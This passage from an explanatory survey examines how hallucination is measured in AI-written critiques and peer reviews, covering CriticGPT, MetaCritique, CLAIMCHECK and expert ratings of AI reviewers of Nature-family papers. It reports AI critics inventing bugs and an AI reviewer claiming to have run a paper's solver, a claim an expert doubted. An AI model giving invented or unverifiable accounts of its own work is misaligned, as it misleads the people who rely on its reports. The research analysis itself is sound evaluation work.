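| Overall quality | "Overall, how good is this critique relative to the others?" | The worst | The best |

On every question except the last, a 4 meant "I'm unsure". A rating on the fake-problem question therefore measures how certain the rater is, not how much of the critique is false, so a critique with one invented bug and a critique with five should both get a 7. The percentage of critiques with a fake problem also depends on whether a 5 ("probably") counts.

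The wording is also slightly confusing, because raters have to choose 1 to say that a critique missed some problems but 7 to say that it has a fake problem. Some raters will have mixed these up, though probably not many, since the form labelled the ends of each scale.

Despite these flaws, the form is clearly better than a single question about helpfulness, because raters can credit a critique for finding a serious bug and still penalize it for making something up.

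Fake problems can be hard to recognise. In one published example, the code encrypts text using a Python library called PyCryptodome. CriticGPT correctly comments that the code throws away a tag needed to detect tampering. It also comments that the library's preferred name is "Cryptodome", and that importing it as "Crypto" risks a clash with an older, insecure library. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this code is a hallucinated bug, without saying which. It is probably the one about the name, because PyCryptodome is installed as "Crypto" and "Cryptodome" belongs to a sister package, although the risk of a clash is real.

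Nobody could discover this from the code alone. The fake-problem question therefore tests factuality as well as factual consistency, and a rater who doesn't know the library has to look it up or guess. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, but McAleese and colleagues saw that they sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, such as how a particular library works. Since the same pool of contractors did the rating, some invented problems probably passed as real.

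Raters clearly agreed most about whether a critique had found the known bug. McAleese and colleagues plotted Krippendorff's alpha for that question and for the ones about comprehensiveness, nitpicks and fake problems, but didn't print the values. The likely reason for the higher agreement is that raters had a description of the bug to compare with the critique, whereas nobody could give them a list of the fake problems. A study of hallucination could similarly plant known false claims in some critiques and check how many the raters catch. Lin and colleagues planted false claims in reviews to test software, and the same test would work on people.

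### People, the model and both together

The hallucination results are also in charts without printed values. Critiques by people working alone were the least likely to contain a fake problem, followed by those from people working with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and then ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as "still quite high".

The people who worked with CriticGPT edited its critiques. They often deleted comments and less often added any, so they mainly filtered its output, though imperfectly. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a short account of the same project, reports that trainers sometimes made mistakes of their own after seeing a hallucination.

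In another test, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT criticise answers that one annotator had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was substantial. Without critiques, a second annotator gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Much of the difference is probably due to real faults, but the test can't separate those from invented ones that convinced the reviewers.

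Length explains part of the gap between people and models. Contractors working alone wrote fewer comments, and a critique with fewer comments has fewer chances to include a false one. Rating a critique as a whole therefore puts long critiques at a disadvantage.

### Finding more faults and inventing more

Longer critiques are more likely to catch a given bug and more likely to contain an invented one. McAleese and colleagues found that models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more real ones. They compare this to the trade-off between precision, the share of a critic's claims that are true, and recall, the share of real faults it finds.

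They built a search procedure to control the balance. The model has to begin a comment by quoting a piece of the code, and it writes four versions. A reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a critique overall, picks the best two. The model then has to add another comment to each, again in four versions, and so on for four rounds. That produces 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The winner is the one with the highest value of

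$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of pieces of code the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each of them.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and a critique with four comments scores 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short one scores higher, 1.2 to 1.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the long one scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4. With the same model, the larger bonus selects critiques that cover more but are less reliable. McAleese and colleagues used four different bonuses to vary the average number of pieces of code CriticGPT commented on from two to five.

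They measured the effect by comparing critics in pairs, because people's ratings are more consistent within a set of critiques than across sets. They converted the comparisons into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. If critics A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the estimated probability that a rater prefers A is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. Like best-worst scaling of summaries, these scores rank critics but don't give a hallucination rate. They also combine hallucinations with nitpicks, so a critic may lose points for making more trivial complaints rather than more false ones.

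As the bonus rose, critiques became more comprehensive but contained more spurious complaints. No setting of CriticGPT alone did as well on both measures at once as people working with it. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between the two would be best for training other models.

A low hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence that a critic is good, because a critic can lower its rate by raising only the most obvious faults, or avoid hallucinating entirely by raising none. The rate is much more informative when reported with the share of known faults that the critic found.

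### MetaCritique: true or false, one unit at a time

A fake-problem question shows whether a critique contains an invention but not how much of it is invented. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, measured the amount with a method they call MetaCritique. It splits a critique into atomic information units, which are claims in the sense used here. GPT-4 does the splitting, and then GPT-4 or a person marks each unit true or false. The precision of the critique is

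$$s_p = \frac{\text{number of true units}}{\text{number of all units}}$$

and $1 - s_p$ is the share of false units.

One of their worked cases starts from a puzzle. A sentence states that Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick because somebody is an injured athlete in bed, and the question is who that is. The right answer is Nick, but a model answered Kevin. Vicuna-33B, an early open model, then criticised this answer in three sentences, which amounted to saying that the answer was right but badly explained. MetaCritique divides the critique into seven units:

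| Unit | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct. | False |
| The justification is unclear. | True |
| The justification could be improved. | True |
| The justification should focus on Kevin being versatile because he isn't injured. | False |
| Kevin can perform various activities. | True |
| Nick is injured and confined to bed. | True |
| The model should explain itself more clearly and concisely. | True |

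Precision is 5/7, or 0.71, so 29% of the units are false. Sun and colleagues also calculate recall, $s_r$, the share of units in a reference critique by GPT-4 that this critique covers, which is 2/5. They combine the two into an F1 score:

$$s_f = \frac{2 s_p s_r}{s_p + s_r} = \frac{20}{39} \approx 0.51$$

(The paper prints 10/39, which leaves out the factor of 2.)

A precision of 0.71 is high for a critique that approves a wrong answer. That error counts no more than the harmless remark that Kevin can perform various activities. Three of the five true units are opinions or advice about the explanation, and the other two are background. MetaCritique has no separate label for evaluative judgements, and one example in GPT-4's instructions treats the claim that an explanation is "clear and concise" as false because the explanation misses the main point. Most people would call that a bad judgement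 rather than a hallucination.

The instructions also define falsehood broadly, counting a unit as false unless it is a factual statement or the available information states or implies it. GPT-4 checks units against the question, the answer and a reference answer it wrote earlier, so a mistake in the reference answer can make a true unit look false.

### How well people agreed on the units

To test the method, Sun and colleagues collected 100 questions with flawed model answers. Each answer had one critique by a person and two by models. Two postgraduate students marked every unit true or false, and a third reviewed their work and settled discrepancies.

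The study reports no kappa or alpha for these labels. But another student, who had not taken part, marked 100 randomly chosen units and matched the final labels 90% of the time for human-written critiques and 86% for model-written ones. GPT-4 matched them 89% and 88% of the time, respectively.

Much of this agreement could arise by chance, since calling every unit in the human critiques true would match about 88% of the labels. If the extra student marked units true at the same rate as in the final labels, the percentages correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.54 for the human critiques and 0.65 for the model critiques. This is moderate agreement, slightly higher than that between the two doctors who checked single facts against medical reviews.

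In the final labels, 12% of the units in critiques by people are false, compared with 28% in critiques by models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. The gap is wider per critique because models wrote more units, 8.1 on average compared with 3.3 for people. That is about 2.3 false units per model critique and 0.4 per human one. People also covered slightly fewer of the units in the reference critiques, 49% compared with 53% for models. When criticising code, people were likewise more often right than models but found less.

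### How the size of a claim changes the rate

As with the measles summary, the hallucination rate for the critique of the Kevin answer depends on the unit counted. With seven units, the rate is 29%. Counted by sentence, it is 67%, because the first sentence contains the false statement that the answer is correct, the second contains the advice that GPT-4 marked false, and the third contains no error. Counted as a whole critique, it is 100%.

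Long claims can lead to an undercount of errors. Suppose a critic of the invented sleep-app paper writes, "The study had 60 participants, never explained how it recruited them, and relied on their own reports of their sleep." Only the number of participants is right. The sentence can count as at most one hallucination if it is rated as a single claim, and it counts as none if a rater gives it a 2 for the part that is true. If it were split into three claims, two of them would probably get the lowest rating.

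A strict rule for mixed claims prevents this but creates the opposite problem. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long answers with citations, and its automatic judge rejects a claim if any part lacks support. In one case, a model correctly reported that a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck treats struggle as part of learning, but in the same claim it added some questions a physics teacher might ask. The judge rejected the whole claim because those questions weren't in the book. Human annotators had accepted it, apparently because the questions were only illustrations. Keeping claims short therefore matters more under a stricter rule.

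Very short claims have a drawback too, because each harmless true statement adds to the number of claims but not to the number of hallucinations, which lowers the hallucination rate. If the two background units about Kevin and Nick didn't count, the rate for that critique would rise from 29% to 40%. A critic that begins by restating the paper would look more accurate than one that made the same criticisms without the summary.

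One way to avoid dilution is to count only criticisms and leave out praise and neutral summary. Gusev (2026) did this in *Twice-Told Critiques*, a study of how often reviewers of the same paper raise the same problem. The study defines a claim as one problem that needs one fix. A cause and its consequence therefore count as one claim, as in "the assumption is too strong, so the bound is loose."

This unit suits Gusev's purpose, but it would need changes to measure hallucinations. It excludes praise, so the count would omit the worst error in the Kevin critique, "The answer is correct." A problem and its consequence also often combine a premise with an evaluative judgement, and raters would need to know which to rate.

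### Errors in extracting claims

Recent models rarely miss a claim. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students list the claims in ten answers to research questions, then compared their lists with those of an automatic extractor. The extractor produced 128 claims, including all 120 that both students had found. Of the other eight, four had been found by one student, three were valid claims that both students had missed, and one should not have been included.

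This is encouraging but limited evidence for critiques. Ten answers is a small sample, and the researchers themselves decided which of the extra claims were valid. The models were also told to cite a source for every factual claim, and the extractor took only claims that had one. Citations make claims easy to find, but criticisms in a review often have none.

Gusev's checks used 218 real peer reviews from Nature-family journals, which people had divided into 1,930 criticisms, and 60 from the AI conference NeurIPS, in which experts had marked 168 weaknesses. GPT-6 Luna, the model that extracted the claims, found 96.7% of the criticisms and 94.2% of the weaknesses. Only 0.7% of its claims about the Nature-family papers fell outside all the criticisms people had listed. Gusev counted a criticism as found if it shared five consecutive words, or all the words of the shorter text, with a quotation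 the model had copied from the review.

Despite its high coverage, the model divided the reviews differently from people. It split 30.0% of the criticisms in the Nature-family reviews into more than one claim, and listed 3.0 more claims per review than people, who listed about nine. Suppose one of nine criticisms is false, a rate of 11%. If the model lists twelve claims, the rate falls to 8% when the false criticism remains a single claim and rises to 17% when it becomes two. Two studies of the same reviews could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of two, even if both found every criticism.

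An extractor can also change a claim's meaning. Gusev instructs the model to turn a question such as "Why no error bars?" into a criticism, and to phrase criticisms as statements about the paper, such as "The paper does not report X". Claims in this form are easier to match across reviews. But if the reviewer only asked about or suspected a problem, someone rating the flat statement for hallucination would blame the reviewer for certainty that the extractor added. Gusev also has the model copy up to 30 of the reviewer's own words next to each claim. Showing raters this quotation with the claim would let them notice when the two don't match.

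## CLAIMCHECK: separate scales for groundedness, agreement and objectivity

*CLAIMCHECK* is a dataset of criticisms of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024, and the source of the 168 weaknesses on which Gusev tested claim extraction. People wrote the reviews, and *CLAIMCHECK* tested whether models could label, rewrite or reproduce the criticisms in them. Its rating scales are the most useful part for measuring hallucination. Where MetaCritique gave each unit of a critique a single verdict of true or false, *CLAIMCHECK* has separate five-point scales for whether a criticism addresses something the paper claims (groundedness), whether it is a good criticism (agreement), and how far it rests on observation instead of opinion (objectivity).

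### Criticisms of rejected papers

The researchers began with 1,575 public reviews of 378 rejected papers. They couldn't use accepted papers, because only the final versions are public and the reviewers had read earlier ones. They kept reviews that contained words such as "claims", "unsupported" or "convincing", then narrowed these to reviews of papers related to language processing, the annotators' main field. This left 60 reviews of 41 papers.

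False criticisms may be rarer in CLAIMCHECK than in reviews generally. Reviewers of rejected papers probably had more real faults to point out, and a reviewer who disputes a specific claim has probably read at least that part of the paper.

In each review, an annotator marked the passages that disputed at least one of the paper's claims. Annotators were told to skip complaints about unclear writing or missing related work unless they concerned a particular claim. Many absence claims therefore fall outside the dataset, but a complaint about a missing experiment counts if it casts doubt on a specific result.

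Annotators then looked for the "target claims" of each weakness, the statements in the paper that it directly disputes. GPT-4o had extracted a list of claims from each paper, and annotators could copy another from the paper if the list lacked the right one. In an example from the instructions, a reviewer doubts that a method beats all its rivals because the confidence intervals overlap. The target is the paper's claim that the method is superior, not its broader claim that the method is effective, which the criticism affects only indirectly. Of the 168 weaknesses, 120 had at least one target claim.

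A target claim is usually the conclusion that a critic attacks, not the fact on which the attack depends. The researchers told GPT-4o to extract findings and contributions and to ignore descriptions of methods. In the invented sleep-app paper, the complaint that participants reported their own sleep would have a target claim such as "The app improves sleep". The wristbands that prove the critic wrong are part of the methods, so GPT-4o would not extract them. Finding the target claim therefore identifies what a criticism is about without checking whether its premise is true.

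All six annotators, five PhD students and one research scientist, also co-wrote the paper and were unpaid. They knew the field better than most hired annotators would, but they had also designed the scales, so other people might find the instructions harder to apply. In the main dataset, only one person marked the weaknesses in each review, and each later label also came from a single annotator. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with the paper, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) explain that they lacked the time and money to repeat the human evaluations, which is why their results have no error bars.

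### What the points on each scale mean

The table paraphrases the instructions for the three scales.

| Scale | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 3 | Meaning of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Less than a 25% chance of finding a claim in the paper that the criticism targets | A 50–75% chance | The criticism quotes or clearly refers to a specific claim |
| Agreement | The criticism makes no sense, is ill-founded, or applies to none of the paper's claims | It is somewhat convincing, or applies in part | It is fully convincing, and the paper would have to revise the claim heavily or drop it |
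| Objectivity | It depends almost entirely on opinion, for example about how exciting the work is | It combines observations with some opinion | It depends almost entirely on observation and valid reasoning |

On the groundedness scale, a 2 means a 25–50% chance and a 4 means more than 75%. The other two scales have no descriptions for 2 and 4, so annotators had to infer their meanings from the neighbouring points. The paper often calls the objectivity scale "subjectivity", which is confusing because a high score means a criticism is objective.

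Groundedness measures how easily a reader can find the claim a criticism disputes, which is different from factual consistency. A critic can quote a claim exactly and then say, falsely, that the paper offers no evidence for it. This criticism would get a 5 for groundedness because the quote identifies the claim.

Under the instructions, a criticism gets a 5 if it explicitly refers to a claim that the paper almost certainly makes, "assuming the reviewer is not a blatant liar". An invented quotation could therefore get a 5. The assumption is reasonable for conference reviewers and saves annotators from searching for every quotation, but models do make up quotations. Anyone who used this scale on model-written critiques would have to look up each quotation.

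The groundedness scores were only meant to help annotators decide how hard to look for target claims, but they were also fairly good forecasts. If each score is read as the midpoint of its range, and a 5 as certainty, the scores imply that about 64% of the weaknesses would have a target claim, and 71% did. The scores may have influenced this result, since annotators could use them as a guide when choosing target claims.

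### Why the lowest agreement score is close to "completely disagree"

Of the three scales, agreement is the closest to the ratings that studies turn into a hallucination rate. An annotator who gives a 1 rejects the criticism outright, much like someone who answers "completely disagree". However, the annotator is judging whether the criticism identifies a real problem with the paper, so the rating depends on both the criticism's premise and its evaluative judgement. A 1 is also defined to cover criticism that does not apply to anything the paper claims, whether or not that criticism is false.

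All four of these criticisms of the sleep-app paper could get a 1:

| Criticism | Why an annotator might reject it | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| "With only 60 participants, the study is far too small to support its conclusion." | The annotator thinks 60 is plenty. | No |
| "Because participants reported their own sleep, the results are unconvincing." | Wristbands recorded their sleep. | Yes |
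| "Four weeks is too short to show that the app cures insomnia, as the paper claims." | The paper makes no such claim. | Yes |
| "A study of shift workers' diets would have been more interesting." | It has no bearing on any claim in the paper. | No |

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a critic writes, "All 50 participants came from one university's mailing list, so the results may not apply to older people." The concern about older people is fair, but the study had 60 participants, not 50. An annotator would probably give the sentence a 4, so a count of 1s would miss the mistake.

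The paper's chart shows that annotators gave 6 weaknesses a 1 for agreement, 15 a 2, 40 a 3, 66 a 4 and 28 a 5. These add up to 155, as do the counts for each of the other two scales, so 13 of the 168 weaknesses are missing from the charts without explanation. Of the 155 weaknesses, 3.9% received a 1, and 13.5% received a 1 or a 2.

This 3.9% is very rough, and it describes criticisms written by people, not models. Even if every rating is correct, sampling error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 8%. Some of the six may also be matters of opinion, and some weaknesses rated 2 or 3 may contain false statements.

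The scores also suggest that annotators didn't follow the description of a 1 literally. Of the 48 weaknesses with no target claim, at least 29 scored above 1, even if all 13 missing scores belong to this group. Having no target claim and scoring above 1 can be consistent, because a criticism can apply to a paper generally without directly disputing a specific sentence. But an annotator who read "does not apply to any claims" more strictly could have given many more 1s to the same criticisms.

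Separate scales should help distinguish false criticisms from opinions the annotator doesn't share. A criticism that scores 1 for agreement and 5 for objectivity is a good candidate for a hallucination, since it appeals to facts and the annotator still rejects it. If a criticism scores 1 on both scales, the disagreement is more likely to be a matter of taste. CLAIMCHECK reports only the totals for each scale, not how the scores combined. The wording of the objectivity scale also leaves it unclear whether a false "observation" counts as objective. One annotator might give the complaint about self-reported sleep a 5 because it is about a checkable fact, while another might give it a 2 because nobody observed what it describes.

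### How far the annotators agreed

In a pilot study before the main annotation, five of the researchers separately labelled the same weaknesses. Krippendorff's alpha was very low for both agreement (0.131) and objectivity (0.182). The paper reports these values multiplied by 100, as 13.1 and 18.2.

The table gives an alpha of 13.1 for agreement and 18.2 for subjectivity, but the text reverses them in both the preprint and the published version. The table may be more reliable, because the same passage of the text also mislabels another alpha. Either way, both values are below 0.667 (66.7 on this scale), the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The annotators disagreed 82% to 87% as much as would be expected by chance.

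They agreed far better on some of the labels for the type of weakness:

| Label | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.776 |
| Related work | 0.524 |
| Insufficient evidence | 0.446 |
| Other | 0.228 |
| Contradictory evidence | 0.179 |
| Clarity | 0.000 |

The figure for novelty measures whether annotators agreed that a criticism was *about* novelty, which is usually obvious from words such as "novel", rather than whether they agreed that the paper was novel. *Peer Reviewing Revisited* (2019) found a similar pattern when raters labelled 450 review comments. Fleiss' kappa was 0.68 for the aspect of the article that a comment addressed but only 0.03 for the comment's impact. Experts apparently recognise the subject of a criticism much more reliably than they judge its worth.

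The low alpha for contradictory evidence is more worrying for a study of hallucination. This label is for criticisms that give evidence that a claim in the paper is false, while "insufficient evidence" is for criticisms that call a claim poorly supported. These experts often disagreed about how to tell the two apart. Annotators of critiques face a similar choice when they decide whether a source contradicts a claim or merely fails to support it.

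The low agreement on the two rating scales did not surprise the researchers. They argue that experts really disagree about whether a criticism is valid, and that their results are typical of real reviewers. This is plausible, since reviewers often recommend opposite decisions about the same paper. But the pilot can't distinguish real disagreement from confusion about the scale, and there are several reasons to suspect confusion.

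The scale descriptions are vague. A 3 for agreement means "somewhat convincing and/or partially applicable", which combines two different qualities, and annotators had to guess what a 2 or a 4 meant. Some passages also contained several criticisms. An analysis added in the published version of *CLAIMCHECK* suggests that annotators divided these passages differently and gave the parts different weights. If a passage makes one good point and two bad ones, one person may give it a 3 and another a 1 even though they agree about every point. Shorter claims would remove this source of disagreement.

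The annotators also disagreed about which claims the criticisms were about. CLAIMCHECK compares their choices using an F1 score, which would be 0.5 if two people each chose two claims and had one in common. The average was 0.285 when only identical choices counted, and 0.458 when similar wording earned partial credit. Annotators with different claims in mind may well rate the same criticism differently.

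Finally, the pilot used only five papers with one review each. At the main dataset's average of 2.8 weaknesses per review, that would be about 14 weaknesses, so a few unusual ones could have changed alpha considerably. If the pilot's scores were as bunched as the main dataset's, where 68% were 3s or 4s, that would also have lowered alpha, as it did for the mostly accurate news summaries.

Experts can agree on claims from reviews when given a different task. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) splits reviews into short claims. Two annotators with training in computer science labelled 300 of them as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined, and reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.96. It probably helped that the claims were short, the guidelines gave concrete examples, and the annotators judged support rather than merit.

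The task was probably also easier, because these claims came from a set labeled using the papers' authors' replies to reviewers, and a reply such as "We agree and have added the experiment" largely determines the label. For the full set of 800 claims, two models with a person as tie-breaker produced one set of labels from these discussions and another from the papers. The two sets matched on only 175 claims, or 22%, when chance would produce about 20%. A kappa of 0.96 on labels based on replies therefore doesn't mean that annotators would agree as well after reading only the paper.

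*Peerify* also suggests that objective criticisms may not be easier to judge than subjective ones. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues needed the human tie-breaker for 41.4% of the objective claims and 38.2% of the subjective ones. The difference is small, but researchers can't assume that restricting a study to factual claims will make the labels reliable.

The pilot probably exaggerates how much experts disagree about the facts. It still gives serious reason for caution about counting 1s on a scale like this, because each rating in the main dataset comes from one person, and another expert might have chosen differently.

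### Asking models to label and rewrite the criticisms

CLAIMCHECK then gave the tasks that people had done to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1, all now long superseded. When the models saw a reviewer's criticism together with the paper, their agreement scores matched the human annotator's with an alpha of 0.14 to 0.27. For the novelty label, alpha was 0.73 to 0.95.

The models therefore matched one person's agreement scores about as well as the experts in the pilot matched each other, or slightly better. This does not show that the models judged criticism well, because if experts barely reproduce one another's scores, a model that does slightly better may still be wrong about many of the criticisms.

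The models could also rewrite a criticism to make it more specific. Two people compared the original and rewritten versions of 20 criticisms per model, without knowing which was which. They preferred o3-mini's version 30% of the time, more than any other model's, but in another 17.5% of cases they judged that it had changed the meaning.

Some published examples show how a rewrite could create a hallucination. In one, a reviewer asked what evidence supported a paper's claim that combining two techniques worked best. GPT-4o rewrote the question as a statement that the paper lacks such evidence, which would be false if the evidence were in an appendix. GPT-4o also removed the line number the reviewer had given for the disputed claim. The *CLAIMCHECK* preprint notes that such deletions make the disputed claim harder to find, so they would also slow down anyone checking the criticism.

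### Criticisms that models wrote themselves

In the hardest task, the models had to find a weakness without seeing what the reviewer had written. Each model received one target claim, the full paper and any related work the researchers had collected for it. The prompt stated that the claim definitely had at least one weakness. The model gathered evidence from the paper and explained the weakness. GPT-4o then reduced the human reviewer's criticism to the part about that claim and compared it with the model's explanation.

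| Model | Different issue | Similar issue | Same issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| o1 | 83.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 11.9% | 6.8% |
| o3-mini | 80.5% | 10.2% | 9.3% |

More than 80% of the models' criticisms thus differed from the reviewers'. A criticism can differ from the reviewers' and still be true, so this figure is not a hallucination rate. For example, if a reviewer says that the sleep-app study had too few participants and a model says that it had no control group, both may be true.

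Human reviewers also raise different problems from one another. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, while an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. Gusev counted the problems shared by two reviews of the same paper and divided by the number in the review with fewer. At the AI conference ICLR, this share averaged 12.0% in 2026 and 21.3% in 2027.

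These comparisons don't fully account for the models' results. Two reviewers who can criticise anything in a paper will naturally choose different topics, but these models were given the claim the reviewer had disputed, so one would expect more overlap. To tell whether 80% is high, we would need to compare the models with a second person who writes a weakness for the same claim. The judging is also uncertain, because GPT-4o prepared the reviewers' criticisms, compared them with the models' and was itself one of the models tested.

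A match with the reviewer doesn't prove that a criticism is true either, because reviewers make mistakes and a model that repeated one would get credit for it. Measuring hallucination would have required people to check the models' criticisms against the papers. CLAIMCHECK didn't collect agreement ratings for these criticisms, so the experiment gives no hallucination rate for any model.

CLAIMCHECK includes a manual review of some of the criticisms, which found that many were too generic. One complained of a lack of "precise evidence" for a link between two quantities. That sort of criticism is hard to call false, because a critic can always ask for more precision. A model that writes mostly vague complaints could therefore get few of the lowest ratings and still be useless to an author.

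A few criticisms were plainly wrong because the model denied that the paper commented on the claim at all. The claims were taken from the papers, so such a denial has to be false, and an annotator could recognise it without knowing the subject. *CLAIMCHECK* gives no count of these denials, but a future study could easily provide one. *TADDLE* (2026), which presents a system for detecting deficient AI-written reviews, lists false statements that a paper lacks something as factual errors and has a separate category for criticism without supporting evidence. An annotator could give either kind a 1 on the agreement scale in *CLAIMCHECK*, so the score alone wouldn't distinguish them.

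## Scientists rating AI reviews of Nature-family papers, item by item

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The journals' human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms and AI wrote the others, whereas *CLAIMCHECK* did not have people rate model-written criticisms. The scientists rated criticisms of papers in their own subfields. The journals eventually published all 82 papers, so the reviewers probably had fewer fatal flaws to find than the reviewers of the rejected papers in *CLAIMCHECK*.

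The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each could read the paper, its figures, its supplementary files and any submitted code, run programs, and search the web. A filter removed the publishers' sites from the search results so the models could not find the published version or the real reviews. The models were warned in the prompt that experts would check every claim. They were also allowed to write a review with no criticisms, which was not an option in the task that Saunders and colleagues set their model.

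An AI reviewer with tools can also make claims about its own actions. In one published example, an AI reviewer reports that it ran a paper's solver on a difficult matrix and got an error. A rater can't confirm this from the paper, so they have to repeat the test or trust the reviewer. One expert wrote about a different criticism, "I doubt AI run the model."

### How the reviews became items

Kim and colleagues define a review item as one criticism of one aspect of the paper. They split the human reviews into items by hand, wherever the reviewer used a bullet point, a word such as "First", or a new paragraph. The AI reviewers wrote their reviews as items, with a limit of five per paper. Each AI item had a main point, followed by quotations and a comment on each quotation. Human reviews averaged 8.8 items and AI reviews averaged 4.2.

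These items are much larger than the claims in MetaCritique. The prompt asked for five to seven sentences of comment on every quotation, so a single AI item could easily contain a dozen statements. Some human items were only questions, such as whether the authors would advise using a particular method, but the experts still had to rate them as correct or incorrect.

The experts knew which reviews came from AI. The rating sheet labeled them "AI Reviewer 1", "2" and "3" without identifying the model, and the format would have revealed that they were AI reviews anyway. An expert who distrusts AI may have rated these items more harshly, and one impressed by their thoroughness may have been more lenient. The study can't show which effect was stronger.

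### Three questions, with an early exit

| Question | Answers | Who gets this question |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the main point of the criticism correct and clearly stated?" | Correct, Not Correct | Every item |
| Does it concern a significant aspect of the paper, in a way that helps improve it? | Significant, Marginally Significant, Not Significant | Only items rated Correct |
| "Is the main point of the criticism well supported by evidence or concrete reasoning?" | Sufficient, Requires more evidence | Only Correct items that are at least Marginally Significant |

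A rating of "Not Correct" therefore ended the questions about that item. This saved time, but it meant nobody recorded whether a false criticism concerned a typo or would have invalidated the paper if true.

Experts were instructed to choose "Not Correct" if they had any slight doubt, including when one aspect of the main point was unclear. A true but confusing criticism therefore gets the same label as an invented one. One expert wrote that an AI reviewer's claims were "actually fine" but marked the item "Not Correct" because it relied on a paper that appeared two years after the one under review.

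*PremiseCheck* (2026), which reuses these ratings to study factual errors in reviews, found that many of the items marked "Not Correct" contained errors of judgement rather than of fact. To separate them, its researchers had GPT-5.5 read each expert's written explanation and decide whether the error was factual. Two of the researchers independently did the same for the 178 comments that had an explanation, and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. That is decent agreement, but it shows that the distinction can be hard to draw even with the expert's explanation.

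The share of "Not Correct" ratings is therefore probably higher than the share of items whose main point is false. It could still miss some hallucinations, because the question covers only the main point. An expert could rate an item "Correct" even if the AI reviewer supported a sound criticism with an invented quotation.

### How often the criticisms were correct

After rating the items, each expert chose the best and the worst of the paper's human reviewers. The table compares these two with the AI reviewers. The first column of results gives each paper equal weight, and the second pools all the ratings.

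| Reviewer | Rated Correct, average per paper (95% interval) | Rated Correct, all ratings pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% (89.2–95.0) | 93.6% of 1,139 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% (80.7–91.2) | 86.9% of 442 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% (78.2–88.6) | 84.6% of 475 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% (76.5–87.1) | 82.6% of 460 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% (73.0–84.6) | 86.0% of 833 |

All three AI reviewers were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often than the top-rated human. The evidence for this difference is weakest for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.046) and strongest for Gemini (p < 0.001). None differed significantly from the lowest-rated human.

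The top-rated human is a demanding standard, and an average human reviewer would be a fairer comparison. The expert who picked the best reviewer had just rated that reviewer's items and would naturally prefer someone whose points seemed correct. Part of the top-rated human's lead therefore comes from how the experts chose.

The lowest-rated human's rank depends on how the ratings are averaged. This reviewer comes last when ratings are averaged per paper but ranks above Claude and Gemini when they are pooled. Suppose a reviewer makes 20 criticisms of one paper and two of another, with one error in each review. The average per paper is 72.5% (the mean of 95% and 50%), while the pooled figure is 91% (20 correct out of 22). A mistake in a short review lowers the average per paper but hardly affects the pooled figure. Any study that reports a hallucination rate has to choose between these two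 methods.

Kim and colleagues also examined the AI criticisms that no human reviewer had raised. Experts rated 81.8% of these correct, against 84.4% of those a human had also raised, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison supports the claim that an AI criticism is about as likely to be right whether or not a human reviewer also made it. Kim and colleagues go too far in concluding that the unmatched items "are not hallucinations", because experts still rejected nearly one in five of them.

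### More significant criticisms, more mistakes

When experts rated an AI reviewer's item correct, they also called it significant 65% to 68% of the time, depending on the reviewer, compared with 53% for the top-rated human and 38% for the lowest-rated human. The AI reviewers did worse on correctness, however.

The instructions explain at least some of this. The AI reviewers were prompted to raise only significant problems, and at most five, whereas the human reviewers also listed typos and stylistic complaints. Kim and colleagues call the limit of five a stricter bar for AI, but a limit also lets a reviewer drop weaker points, which raises the average. The top-rated humans received 570 ratings of "Significant" in total, more than twice as many as any AI reviewer.

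Some of the AI reviewers' errors may also come from attempting harder criticisms. A reviewer who points out a typo is rarely wrong, but one who argues that a study's validation is circular has to understand the whole design. If the AI reviewers attempted mostly major criticisms, they would make more mistakes than equally careful humans who mixed major and minor ones. This can't be tested by comparing correctness among major criticisms alone, because the experts never rated the significance of incorrect items.

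Kim and colleagues combine the three questions by counting the items that are correct, significant and well supported. On this measure GPT-5.2 averaged 60.0% per paper, ahead of the top-rated human at 48.2%, while Claude (53.1%) and Gemini (50.2%) did not differ clearly from the top-rated human. This is a reasonable measure of how useful a review is to an author but a poor guide to hallucination, since GPT-5.2 scored higher while making more incorrect criticisms.

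### When two experts rated the same item

For 27 of the papers, a second expert independently rated every item, which gave 908 items with two ratings. The two experts agreed on 85.8% of these items. Both chose "Correct" for 743 and "Not Correct" for 36, and they split on the other 129.

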